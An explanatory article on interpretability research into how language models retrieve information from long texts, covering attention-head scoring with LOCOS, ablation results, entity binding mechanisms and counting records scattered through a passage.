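The next step compares this vector with the answer. Let u be the answer token's own vector in the unembedding, which the model multiplies by the final state to get that token's logit. The contribution from position j is then

φᵢⱼ = u · oᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ (u · OVxⱼ)

The weight aᵢⱼ depends on where the head reads, and the term in brackets depends on what it writes. The third column of the table corresponds to the term in brackets, and the last column corresponds to φ.

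A head could also favour "Yuki" slightly wherever it reads, for example because its OV circuit promotes names in general. To correct for this, LOCOS subtracts what a stretch of ordinary text of the same length would contribute. For a needle of n tokens in a text of N tokens,

contrast = Σ φᵢⱼ over the needle − (n / (N − n)) · Σ φᵢⱼ over the rest of the text

In another illustrative example, Gema and colleagues place a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text. The needle contributes 4.7 to "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3. An average stretch of 12 tokens outside the needle therefore contributes 12/2,988 × 58.3, or about 0.23, so the contrast is 4.7 − 0.23, or about 4.5. The rest of the text contributes more in total, but a needle token contributes on average about 20 times as much as a token elsewhere.

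The final score is the average contrast over the answer tokens in every trial the model answered correctly. In the same example, the head's average is 3.8 over 247 answer tokens from 200 trials, and its contrast is positive in 188 of those trials. The real experiments used ten text lengths from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, with the needle placed at ten depths at each length.

Gema and colleagues also proved that LOCOS and the copying score rank heads the same way under three conditions. Each head must write the token it attends to without changing it, different tokens must have nearly perpendicular unembedding vectors, and each head must put most of its attention on one token. These assumptions are reasonable for copying a sentence. On NoLiMa, a head that reads "Yuki" from the state at "Tower" breaks the first condition, because it doesn't write the token it attends to.

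### What the models lose without these heads

The researchers then disabled the highest-scoring heads and tested the models on 800 trials they had not used to select those heads. They measured performance with ROUGE-L, the largest share of the correct answer's words that appear in the same order in the model's answer, even if other words come between them. If the correct answer is just "Yuki", any answer containing that name scores 1 and any other scores 0, so the average is roughly the share of questions the model gets right.

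Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads brought the NoLiMa score close to zero in five of the six models. In Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, the score fell from 0.401 to 0.000. Disabling the most damaging set of 50 heads chosen by an earlier method lowered it only to 0.292.

Disabling the same heads also lowered scores on an ordinary needle test, which measures literal copying, in five of the six models, although less steeply than on NoLiMa. LOCOS therefore finds a mixture of heads, some of which help with both copying and inference, and doesn't isolate a separate mechanism for inference.

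Without these heads, the models could still answer questions about well-known facts, match cities to countries, and add or subtract two numbers about as well as before. NoLiMa requires much the same kind of knowledge as the city questions, so the missing heads probably don't store facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The arithmetic questions require reading two numbers from the prompt, so the models could evidently still carry information across a short distance.

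Gema and colleagues also disabled the same 50 heads on two other long-text tests. MuSiQue's questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08. In BABILong, a simple story is hidden in a long text. In one example, Daniel picks up a football and later goes to the kitchen, and the question is where the football is. The story mentions many rooms and people, so copying a likely room isn't enough. Disabling the heads lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on this test from 0.62 to 0.20.

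The results for the other models were less consistent. Across all six models and both tests, disabling the LOCOS heads lowered accuracy the most in 6 of 12 comparisons. On MuSiQue, disabling the heads with the highest copying scores lowered accuracy more than disabling the LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo. On BABILong, however, disabling the copying heads slightly improved accuracy in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo, while disabling the LOCOS heads lowered it in every model. Disabling random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

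### Is the result circular?

LOCOS selects heads that raise the logit of the correct answer. Disabling them should therefore make that answer less likely, whether or not they retrieve anything. If so, the collapse on NoLiMa would be weak evidence that these heads retrieve information.

To test this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative LOCOS scores. They describe these as heads that push towards the answer mainly from positions outside the needle. Performance on NoLiMa stayed close to normal in all six models, so pushing towards the answer isn't enough to make a head important. It seems to matter that the push comes from the needle.

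This control, which the researchers call bottom-k, addresses much of the objection, but the two groups of heads differ in other ways. In every model, a few heads had large positive scores and most were near zero, so the heads at the bottom may have weaker effects. A negative score can also mean that a head lowers the answer's logit when it reads the needle, and removing such a head should help the model. A closer comparison would use heads that raise the answer's logit just as much by reading other parts of the text.

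The tests of stored facts are separate evidence against circularity. If the top heads only promoted whatever token the model was about to write, disabling them should have damaged its answers from stored facts too.

### Testing reading and writing separately

Gema and colleagues disabled a head by replacing its query with an average query, computed from 50 trials. The question could then no longer affect where the head read through its query, but the head still wrote something because its value and output matrices were unchanged. They also replaced the query at every token position, although LOCOS measures only what a head writes while the model produces its answer. Some of the damage could therefore come from work that the same heads do earlier, such as when the model reads the question.

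A stricter intervention removes the head's output. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, did this in four models that process both text and images. First they gave each model several photographs and asked it to choose the caption for the one containing, say, a zebra. They measured how much attention each head gave to each photograph at the word "zebra". The "pointer heads" were those that most often gave the right photograph the most attention. They also trained a small network on each head's output to identify the right photograph among 1,200. The "writer heads" were those for which this worked best. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 on both lists.

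Park and colleagues then set the outputs of different groups of heads to zero while the models answered questions such as whether the picture with a sofa also contains a bottle. Removing heads that were on both lists did the most consistent damage. Removing pointer-only heads had a smaller and less regular effect, and removing writer-only heads was hardly different from removing random heads.

The writers' outputs are an example of information that is decodable but apparently unused. A trained network could identify the photograph from them, yet the model seemed not to need them. The researchers removed these outputs only from the part of the question that starts with the name of the object, so the heads could still matter elsewhere. LOCOS avoids some of this uncertainty because it uses the model's own unembedding instead of a trained probe. But a vector that points towards "Yuki" when a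 head writes it may no longer point that way in the last layer.

### When the output doesn't go straight to the answer

LOCOS treats each head's output as if it reached the unembedding unchanged. But the model rescales the final state, and later layers can change the effect of what a head wrote. Another head might amplify or cancel it. A feed-forward network might turn a vector that doesn't resemble "Yuki" into one that does, in which case LOCOS would underestimate the original head's contribution.

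*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) demonstrates cancellation in a four-layer model, where later components erase much of what a head in the first layer writes. A researcher who projects that head's output directly onto the vocabulary can therefore conclude that the head affects the prediction even though little of its output survives.

A late head's output passes through fewer layers that could alter or erase it, so LOCOS tends to favour late heads. In Qwen3-8B, the highest-scoring groups of heads are in layers 29 to 34 of 36. An early head that writes "Yuki" into the state at "Tower" may also be essential to retrieval, but LOCOS doesn't count that step because it happens before the answer position.

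Gema and colleagues tried to correct for the effect of later layers with the tuned lens. In Gemma-3-27B, most high-scoring heads were still in layers 35 to 60, but two heads in layer 11 also scored high. The lens's trained translation is linear, so it can't account for everything a feed-forward network does.

Gemma-3-27B also produced the least favorable result for LOCOS. As a control, the researchers ranked heads by the same contrast between the needle and the rest of the text, but used only attention weights, not what the heads wrote. When they disabled many heads, using this simpler ranking to choose them did more damage than using LOCOS. Adding the tuned lens to LOCOS closed much of the gap, but made its ranking worse when they disabled only a few heads, where the original LOCOS did best. In this model, measuring what a head writes doesn't consistently improve on measuring where it reads.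 LOCOS's advantage over older methods may come partly from comparing the needle with the rest of the text.

Activation patching can detect indirect effects that LOCOS misses. Gema and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B once with the needle and once with it removed or scrambled. They copied the output of one head at a time from the first run into the second and measured how much this raised the correct answer relative to its strongest competitor. Only 2 of the top 10 heads in Qwen3-8B and 3 of the top 10 in Gemma-3-12B were also in the LOCOS top 10. That is still far more overlap than chance would produce, and both methods mostly chose heads in late layers.

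Some of the disagreement may arise because several heads do the same job, so restoring one of them might change little even though disabling the whole group severely hurts performance. LOCOS may also include heads that don't matter. In Gemma-3-12B it selected several heads in the first layer that patching did not select. Those heads read only the original tokens, before any information has moved between positions, so no position they read can encode the fact that Yuki lives near the tower. They might score well simply because they copy names and the needle contains "Yuki".

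### Longer texts and competing passages

The researchers scored and tested heads on NoLiMa texts of only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, and models do much worse on longer ones. According to Modarressi and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B scored 73.3% at 1,000 tokens, 48.1% at 4,000 and 9.5% at 32,000. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports a similar decline for the smaller Qwen3-4B, from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000. On a more ordinary question-answering task, the same model fell only from 85.2% to 75.4% over that range, so length lowers accuracy much more when the question and the passage share few words.

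Dilution could explain part of this decline. A head that must connect "Paris" with "Eiffel Tower" may give the relevant passage a smaller lead in attention score than a head that can match identical words, so its attention to the passage may fade sooner as the text grows. The LOCOS experiments can't confirm this, because they select heads using correct answers in short texts. Researchers could compute the LOCOS score for the correct name when a model answers wrongly in a longer text. If the heads still favoured "Yuki", the error would come from how later layers use their output, or from other parts of the model favouring another name more strongly.

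The contrast with the rest of the text also works best when only one passage is relevant. If other passages point to the same answer, their contributions increase the amount LOCOS subtracts, so a head that gathers evidence from several places could get a low score even if the model depends on it.

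## Who goes with what: retrieving one name from many similar pairs

In the needle tests, one relevant passage contained the answer. Many documents instead contain a long run of facts in the same form, such as a staff list that pairs twenty names with twenty departments. A model can find such a list easily and still read the wrong line. To answer correctly, it has to keep track of which name goes with which department. Researchers call this binding, and they call the items it connects entities.

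Early work suggested that models do this by the order in which the pairs appear. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model gives the members of a pair matching vectors, which they called binding IDs. The model could reliably distinguish two of these vectors only when they were far apart. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) then reported that a few directions in the intermediate states mainly encode order of appearance, and that changing the states along them changes which items the model pairs together. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, likewise concluded that models track the position of the correct entity. On this view, a model asked who loves pie after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" finds that pie is in the second pair, then retrieves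 the name from the second pair.

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this account on lists of up to 20 groups and found that it breaks down in the middle of the list, where models also rely on two other mechanisms.

### Three ways to find the right group

In the positional mechanism, the state at the answer position holds the group's place in the list, such as "second". A later attention head uses this to find the second group and reads the missing member from it.

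In the lexical mechanism, the state holds the entity named in the question. If the question is what Tim loves, a head attends to the food whose state links it to Tim. This is possible when the text reads "Tim loves tea", because "tea" comes after "Tim" and its state can include the name.

If the question is who loves tea, the lexical mechanism can't work, because the state at "Tim" was complete before the model read "tea". The reflexive mechanism instead stores a pointer to Tim in the state at "tea". This pointer is information that a later query can use to find the token "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model fetches the pointer from the first "tea", passes it to the answer position and uses it to find the name. The mechanism is called reflexive because the pointer comes from the same token it leads back to.

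Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked for this extra step in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, by preventing the entity in the question from attending to certain earlier tokens. When the answer came first in its pair, blocking attention to the entity's earlier occurrence and the token after it in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6%. When the answer came last, accuracy was still 90% even with attention to all entities in the list blocked at every layer. The lexical mechanism evidently doesn't need information from the list at that stage, since the question already contains the name.

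### Paired texts that separate the mechanisms

For an ordinary question, all three mechanisms give the same answer, so the answer can't show which one the model used. The researchers therefore wrote pairs of texts for activation patching. This is one of their examples, with the sentences reduced to their entities.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Pair 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
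| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Second text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They ran the model on both texts and, at one layer, copied the last token's state from the second run into the first. From that layer on, the model could still read the original list, but the state at the last token came from the question about Ann.

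- If that state holds a position, it is "second", and the model should answer "jam", from the second pair of the original text.
- If it holds the name in the question, it is "Ann", and the model should answer "ale", which Ann loves in the original text.
- If it holds a pointer to the answer, the model should find "pie" in the original text and answer with that, although there it belongs to Pete.
- If the copied state has no effect, the answer should remain "tea".

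The researchers needed to patch after the last token had collected the information but before the model had retrieved the answer. For each model, they chose the last layer before retrieval begins, which is layer 18 in Gemma 2 2B.

### Position works at the ends of the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They wrote ten tasks, most of them with three entities per group, such as a musician, a genre and an instrument. They tested two of the models on all ten tasks and the other seven on only two tasks.

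When the copied position was at the beginning or end of a 20-group list, the positional mechanism alone determined nearly all the answers. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms had more influence. The reflexive mechanism was stronger when the answer came first in its group, the lexical mechanism was stronger when it came last, and both contributed when it was in between. This pattern would be expected because tokens cannot attend to later tokens.

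Some answers matched none of the three predictions. Most of these came from groups near the copied position, and they became rarer with distance. If the patch copied "tenth", for example, the model might answer with an entity from the ninth or twelfth group. The states seem to encode positions in the middle of the list only roughly, which is consistent with the probe results. Probes could easily identify the first and last groups from the model's states but confused those in the middle, and the confusion grew with the number of groups.

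A list of 20 groups also has more tokens than a list of five, so attention dilution could have produced the same pattern. To check, the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler until they were as long as the 20-group list. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so at these lengths the number of competing groups matters more than the number of tokens.

This helps explain why position had seemed enough to account for the models' behaviour. Some of the earlier studies used lists of two or three groups, where at most one group is in the middle. Others used lists of seven groups, and position predicted the models' behaviour less well in those studies.

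The 20% figure comes from a patch that creates a conflict ordinary text doesn't contain, so it doesn't mean that the models get most questions about the middle of a list wrong. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the answer that both mechanisms supported.

### The same signals inside attention heads

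In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) looked for positional and lexical signals in the QK circuits of individual heads. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B lists of nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held a particular object. For heads that often attended to the right box, they compared how queries and keys interact when the order matches and when it doesn't, and did the same for the object's identity. Order usually took up two or three dimensions of the query and key vectors, and identity took up nine or ten.

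Exchanging the order part of two boxes' keys moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one. Exchanging the identity part also moved some of it, and exchanging both moved most of it. Random parts of the same size had almost no effect.

An attention score is a sum over the dimensions of the query, so Lee and colleagues could also split each score into parts due to order and identity, plus a remainder. In one example, the order part wrongly supported Box B and the identity part wrongly supported Box A. An attention map might not show this, because the softmax shrinks the weights of all but the highest-scoring positions.

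Training affects how much a model relies on each signal. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to match coloured shapes with labels in lists of up to eight objects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' patching test showed that the model relied almost entirely on position, and it answered only 37.2% of questions correctly on longer lists. They then trained it on pictures of the shapes, in which an object's location is irrelevant, and afterwards on a mixture that was mostly text. The model then relied mainly on content, and its accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%, although its training had still never included more than eight objects at once.

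Part of this gain may have come from the pictures' longer token sequences. Inserting meaningless tokens between the pairs in the text also raised accuracy, but only to 57.5%, and the model still relied mostly on position. In the Qwen 2, 2.5 and 3 families, the versions trained on images also had a higher ratio of lexical to positional influence than the text-only versions. The difference was small in the first two families and larger in Qwen 3 (2.46 compared with 1.82).

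### A pointer to the answer, or the answer itself

When the patched model answers "pie", the copied state may have held either a pointer to that word or the finished answer. If it held the finished answer, no reflexive mechanism would be needed. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word that appears nowhere in the original text. A finished answer would make the patched model say "cod", whereas a pointer would have no matching word in the original text, so the model would have to answer with something else.

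When the researchers patched Gemma 2 2B at the last layer before retrieval, it did not answer with the missing word. When they patched one layer later, it did, so the model isn't merely avoiding words that aren't in its text. The state at the answer position therefore changes from holding a pointer to holding the answer within a single layer.

They also left the word in the text but blocked the answer position from reading it, and the result was the same. When the word that a lexical or reflexive pointer leads to was missing, the model relied instead on rough information about position.

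The logit lens could miss all the words a model is likely to retrieve. Just before retrieval, the intermediate state already determines which words these are, but the model still has to go back to the text to produce them. A trained probe might do better, since a pointer to "cod" probably has to contain something specific to cod.

### Adding up the support for each candidate

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group i in the list a logit:

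Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref · 1[i = i_R]

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is the height at i of a Gaussian (bell curve) centred on i_P with standard deviation σ. The term 1[i = i_L] is 1 for the lexical group and 0 for all others, and the reflexive term works the same way. A softmax over the groups turns the logits into probabilities.

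The researchers fitted the weights to the model's behaviour. The positional weight is a single number, while the lexical and reflexive weights can vary with the group they point to. The width of the bell curve also depends on position:

σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

where n is the number of groups. In the fitted curves, σ is small at the beginning of the list, grows towards the middle and shrinks again near the end.

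Suppose a list has 20 groups, and the positional mechanism points to group 10, the lexical mechanism to group 4 and the reflexive mechanism to group 16. Take the invented weights w_pos = 20, w_lex = 4 and w_ref = 3, and let σ = 2. The bell curve has a height of 1/(2√(2π)), or about 0.1995, at its centre, so group 10 gets a logit of 20 × 0.1995 = 3.99.

| Group | Positional term | Lexical term | Reflexive term | Logit | Probability |
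|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 | 4 | 0 | 4.04 | 24% |
| 8 and 12 (each) | 2.42 | 0 | 0 | 2.42 | 5% |
| 9 and 11 (each) | 3.52 | 0 | 0 | 3.52 | 14% |
| 10 | 3.99 | 0 | 0 | 3.99 | 22% |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0 | 3 | 3.04 | 9% |
| The other 13 together | | | | | 8% |

Group 4 is the most likely single answer, but groups 8 to 12 together have 59% of the probability. So a single state at one token gives substantial support to half a dozen candidates.

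If all three mechanisms point to group 10, its logit is 3.99 + 4 + 3 = 10.99, and its probability rises to 99.8%. Combining the signals this way can make a model's answer reliable even though each signal alone is weak or blurred.

The same weights also show why position dominates at the ends. The area under a bell curve is fixed, so a narrower curve is taller. With σ = 0.5 at group 1, the positional term is about 16, and alternatives with logits of 4 and 3 get almost no probability.

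### How well the formula fits

To fit the formula, the researchers patched Gemma 2 2B 150 times for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They used 70% of the combinations for fitting and tested the result on combinations they had held back. Their measure of similarity between the predicted probabilities p and the model's probabilities q was

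similarity = 1 − ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) − ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2

It equals 1 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. These are the results for the music task.

| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
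| Bell curve over positions only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Lexical and reflexive terms only | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The full formula averages 0.95. Exact position alone, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the prevailing view, averages 0.44, below the 0.50 for a uniform guess. This comparison is harsh on the exact-position version, which puts all its probability on one group and so scores badly whenever the model spreads its probability across several, even if the spread is centred on the right place. With a bell curve, position alone reaches 0.69 to 0.84, and 0.78 to 0.86 in Qwen2.5 7B on the same task. Much of the improvement over the older view comes from treating position as approximate, and the rest comes from the lexical and reflexive terms.

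The 0.95 measures the formula's agreement with averages over many texts, and only among the entities in the list. It doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

The formula also leaves out some interactions between mechanisms that point to nearby groups. When the lexical and positional mechanisms did so, the lexical signal grew stronger and the positional one weaker. With the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, the reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one. The formula still fits closely, which suggests that these effects change the averages only a little.

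### Filler text and the middle of the list

To make the lists more like ordinary documents, the researchers put filler sentences between the groups. These sentences, such as "this is a known fact", contain no entities to keep track of. With up to 500 tokens of filler after each group, the text reached about 10,000 tokens.

In Gemma 2 2B, the pattern stayed much the same even when filler made the text ten times as long as the original list. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, the positional mechanism strengthened slightly, and answers from nearby groups became slightly more common. Positional information also became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, almost none of it was left for the first half of the list, except for the first group, while more was left for the second half.

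Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a weakening lexical mechanism, combined with an increasingly noisy positional one, might explain why models get "lost in the middle" of long prompts. The idea is plausible but doesn't fit their data exactly, because positional information faded across nearly the whole first half of the list, which would put the weak spot earlier than the middle. The experiment also measured which mechanism controls the answer after a patch, not how often the unpatched model answers correctly at each position. Chowdhury's derivation of a U-shaped bias in untrained transformers offers a different explanation that doesn't involve binding.

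Errors made without patching may look different from those made after it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave small open models lists of entities and their assigned tasks, followed by unrelated text and a question about one entity. With eight pairs and no unrelated text, eight models recalled between 27% and 96% of the assignments. After 256 tokens of unrelated text, none recalled more than 31%. An entity's position in the list helped predict whether a model would get it wrong. Accuracy was highest at the start of the list and didn't recover at the end, but the wrong answers came from neighbouring pairs no more often than chance. The unrelated text before the question may have removed the advantage of the last pairs, though the experiment didn't test this.

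Ravulapalli and Chadha also point out that recall scores alone can't show whether a model failed to store a pair or failed to find it. Suppose a model stores a pair with probability s, finds a stored pair with probability a, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability b. Its accuracy is then b + (1 − b)sa. Accuracy depends on s and a only through their product, so perfect storage with poor access can give the same score as poor storage with perfect access. The correct pairing can be decoded from a model's states even when its answer is wrong.

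On simple lookups, some newer models show no weakness in the middle of the text. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash retrieved all 26 test facts from very long texts, wherever they were. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no such weakness in Claude when each question specified a unique combination of drug, target and assay, even with 97.5% of the model's context window full. A unique combination should make lexical matching easy, so the Claude result is compatible with Gur-Arieh and colleagues' idea, but neither study measured the models' internal states.

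### Lookbacks in stories about beliefs

The pointers in these experiments are an example of a more general pattern, which *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) calls a lookback. The model copies one piece of identifying information, such as "second character", to two places. One copy, called the address, is stored at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is content that may be needed later. The other copy, called the pointer, is stored at the later token where the content is used. An attention head at the later token forms a query from the pointer that matches the key formed from the address, then brings the payload forward through its OV circuit.

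A model that reads a document before the question can store addresses beside the facts in advance, and later needs only a matching pointer.

Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in Llama-3-70B using short stories about two characters. In one, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, and the model must say what one of them believes a container holds. According to the researchers, the model uses two lookbacks. The first uses the character's and container's places in the order to find the drink's place, for example "second". The next lookback uses that place to fetch the word "coffee".

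They tested the second lookback by patching the last token, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did later. The other text introduced the characters in the opposite order and used new drinks, so its answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. Patching after layer 56 changed the original answer from "coffee" to "tea", so the state already held the word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", which was the first drink in the original story but the correct answer to neither text. The copied state evidently held "first", and the model used it to retrieve the drink in that position. The researchers conclude that retrieval happens between layers 52 and 56.

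If the story adds that one character can see the other, the model uses another lookback to take this into account. To test this, Prakash and colleagues took the sentence about who can see whom from a story in which the characters can see each other, and patched its states into a story in which they can't. Patching the sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, while patching the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, the answer changed only when they patched both sets of tokens. We would expect this if the address is in the sentence, the pointer is in the question, and the two have to match.

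Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed that a pointer can hold a name as well as a position, or lead directly to the answer. The stories in the belief experiments had only two characters, so every character was at one end of the list, where position is most reliable. Each test used 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the experiments don't show what happens when a lookback fails.

Prakash and colleagues found lookbacks in stories about beliefs, but the mechanism may not be specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026) reports that the signal separating a character's false belief from reality also responds when a photograph or the state of a computer program differs from reality. The researchers found no separate mechanism for beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) concludes that believed and real values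 share one place in the model's states, and that a separate signal selects between them. That signal may be similar to a lookback's pointer, but nobody has tested this by changing the match between queries and keys.

### Beyond template sentences

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried 12 phrasings in their lists, such as "was left in" and "ended up in" for objects in boxes, and the results barely changed. But every entity appeared in only one group, and no later text changed the facts in the list. A real document may give the same person several attributes, refer to them by a pronoun, or correct an earlier statement.

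Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, studied texts that give several facts about each entity, such as where a person was born and where they live now. In the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found a grid-like arrangement with one direction for the entity and another for the relation. Moving a state from one cell to another changed the model's answer to match, so a single position in a list is too simple a description of how the models keep track of these facts. The grid was clear in machine-written stories, but in a set of real documents they could identify it only in passages that resembled their training examples.

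Changes to bindings are harder to study. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) describes how models update their bindings after two boxes swap contents, but the experiments involved only one swap, with boxes labeled by letter and object names one token long. It is not yet known whether the same circuit handles several changes in a row, or objects being added and removed.

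The filler in the 10,000-token test was also unusually harmless. Since the number of competing groups affected the models more than the length of the text did, a real document of that length, full of other names and near matches, would probably be harder.

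## Counting facts scattered through a long passage

To count how many times something occurs in a document, a model must find every relevant passage and count each occurrence exactly once. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared models that answer such questions immediately with models that first reason in writing, and found that the two gather information from the text differently.

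The researchers scattered short records through essays by the investor Paul Graham. One record reads, "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." Each record in a passage names a different city, and the model has to output the number of records in the passage.

### Accuracy with and without written reasoning

Shan and colleagues tested 12 groups of models on passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens with 1 to 20 records, using 30 passages for each combination. In ten groups, the same model can answer with or without reasoning. In the other two, they compared a standard model with a separate reasoning version.

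When the models answered directly, their median accuracy on 1,000-token passages fell from 100% with 3 records to 30% with 10 and 0% with 20. These passages fill less than two pages, so their length can hardly be the main problem.

Written reasoning raised every group's accuracy, averaged over all counts and lengths, by 28 to 63 percentage points. Accuracy rose from 45.3% to 96.5% in Qwen3-8B and from 29.2% to 79.4% in Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. The researchers then looked inside these two models, using passages of about 10,000 tokens.

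Passage length still affects accuracy when a model reasons before answering. When Gemma 4 E4B reasoned first, it counted five records correctly in every 1,000-token passage but in only 43% of the 20,000-token passages. Answering directly, it was correct in 33% of the 20,000-token passages. At 100,000 tokens, reasoning made the larger Qwen3-32B worse at counting a single record, reducing its correct answers from 22 to 14 out of 30. In 12 of its 16 failures, it reached the output limit of 4,096 tokens, usually because it kept repeating the same phrases.

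### Broad retrieval: reading all the records at once

A model that answers directly has to combine the information from all the records at the answer position, which in this test is the last token of "Total:". Some heads there attend to many records at once, which Shan and colleagues call broad retrieval. To score a head, let mⱼ be the attention weight it gives to record j, M the sum of these weights over all N records, and pⱼ = mⱼ/M the share that record j receives. Then

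H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

broad retrieval score = M · exp(H) / N

H is the entropy of the shares, and exp(H) is the effective number of records the head attends to. It equals N if all records get equal shares and 1 if one record gets the whole share. A head therefore scores high only if it attends mostly to records and covers most of them. Three imaginary heads would score as follows on a passage with 10 records.

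| Attention to all records together | Spread of that attention | Effective number of records | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | evenly over all 10 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | evenly over 2 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.10 | evenly over all 10 | 10 | 0.10 |

In Qwen3-8B, the effective number for the 32 highest-scoring heads averaged 81% of the records. In Gemma 4 E4B, where only 56 heads can read the whole passage, the average for the top 6 was 80%.

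Attention isn't well suited to counting, because a head writes a weighted average of what it reads, and the average of ten similar records is much the same as the average of five. Additional records can still affect the output by taking attention from the rest of the text, but each one takes less than the one before. Suppose N records together receive N/(N + 10) of a head's attention. A third record raises that share from 0.17 to 0.23, while a twentieth raises it only from 0.66 to 0.67.

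This is a simplified example, but the states at the answer position do become crowded as the count grows. The average states for neighbouring counts near 9 were about 6% as far apart as those near 2 in Qwen3-8B, and about 11% as far apart in Gemma. The scatter of individual states around these averages changed much less, so neighbouring counts were about eight times harder to tell apart relative to the scatter. *Count Me If You Can* (Bai and Mehrotra) reports similar crowding in two models with about 30 billion parameters, where the average states for neighbouring high counts were 3 to 6 times closer together than those for low counts.

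### From the records to the answer position

Shan and colleagues describe direct counting in three stages, each of which they tested with a different intervention. Information about the count forms at the records in the early layers, heads in the middle layers then gather it, and the answer position combines it into a total.

For the early layers, they replaced the records with ordinary text of the same length, then patched the original states back in at those positions, one layer at a time. They measured how much this reduced the error in the count, as a share of the true count. The reduction was about 50% when they patched layer 1. It fell below 5% after layer 23 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 18 of 42 in Gemma, so by then most of the information had moved to other positions.

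But the layer 1 result is weak evidence of when a count forms, because the states there still closely reflect the words, and later layers could compute everything else from them.

In the middle layers, the researchers ablated Qwen3-8B's 32 broad retrieval heads at the answer position only. The model's answer changed by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% when they ablated random heads from the same layers. In Gemma, ablating six heads changed the answer by 24.7%, compared with 6.0% for random heads. These passages had at most five records. Qwen3-8B miscounted 67.5% of the passages it had originally counted correctly when the selected heads were ablated, compared with 8.8% when random heads were ablated.

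For the last stage, they replaced the state at the answer position with the state from a passage with a different count. In the final layer, this changed the answer to the other passage's count in 23 of 24 cases in Qwen3-8B and all 26 in Gemma. A patch there is almost certain to work, since only the rescaling and the unembedding come after it.

A more informative test removed three directions that separate the average states for different counts from the state at the answer position. In layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, removing them increased the error more than removing other directions of about the same size did, by 54% of the true count. In layer 38 of Gemma, the difference was 52%.

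### A readable count that doesn't move the answer

Direct counting is harder for a language model than probe results suggest. Shan and colleagues trained a regression on the model's state at the last token of each record to predict how many records it had read so far. On new passages, the regression's R², the share of the variation it explains, was 0.91 for Qwen3-8B and 0.83 for Gemma. Taken alone, these scores would suggest that the model keeps a running count and only has to read it off at the last record.

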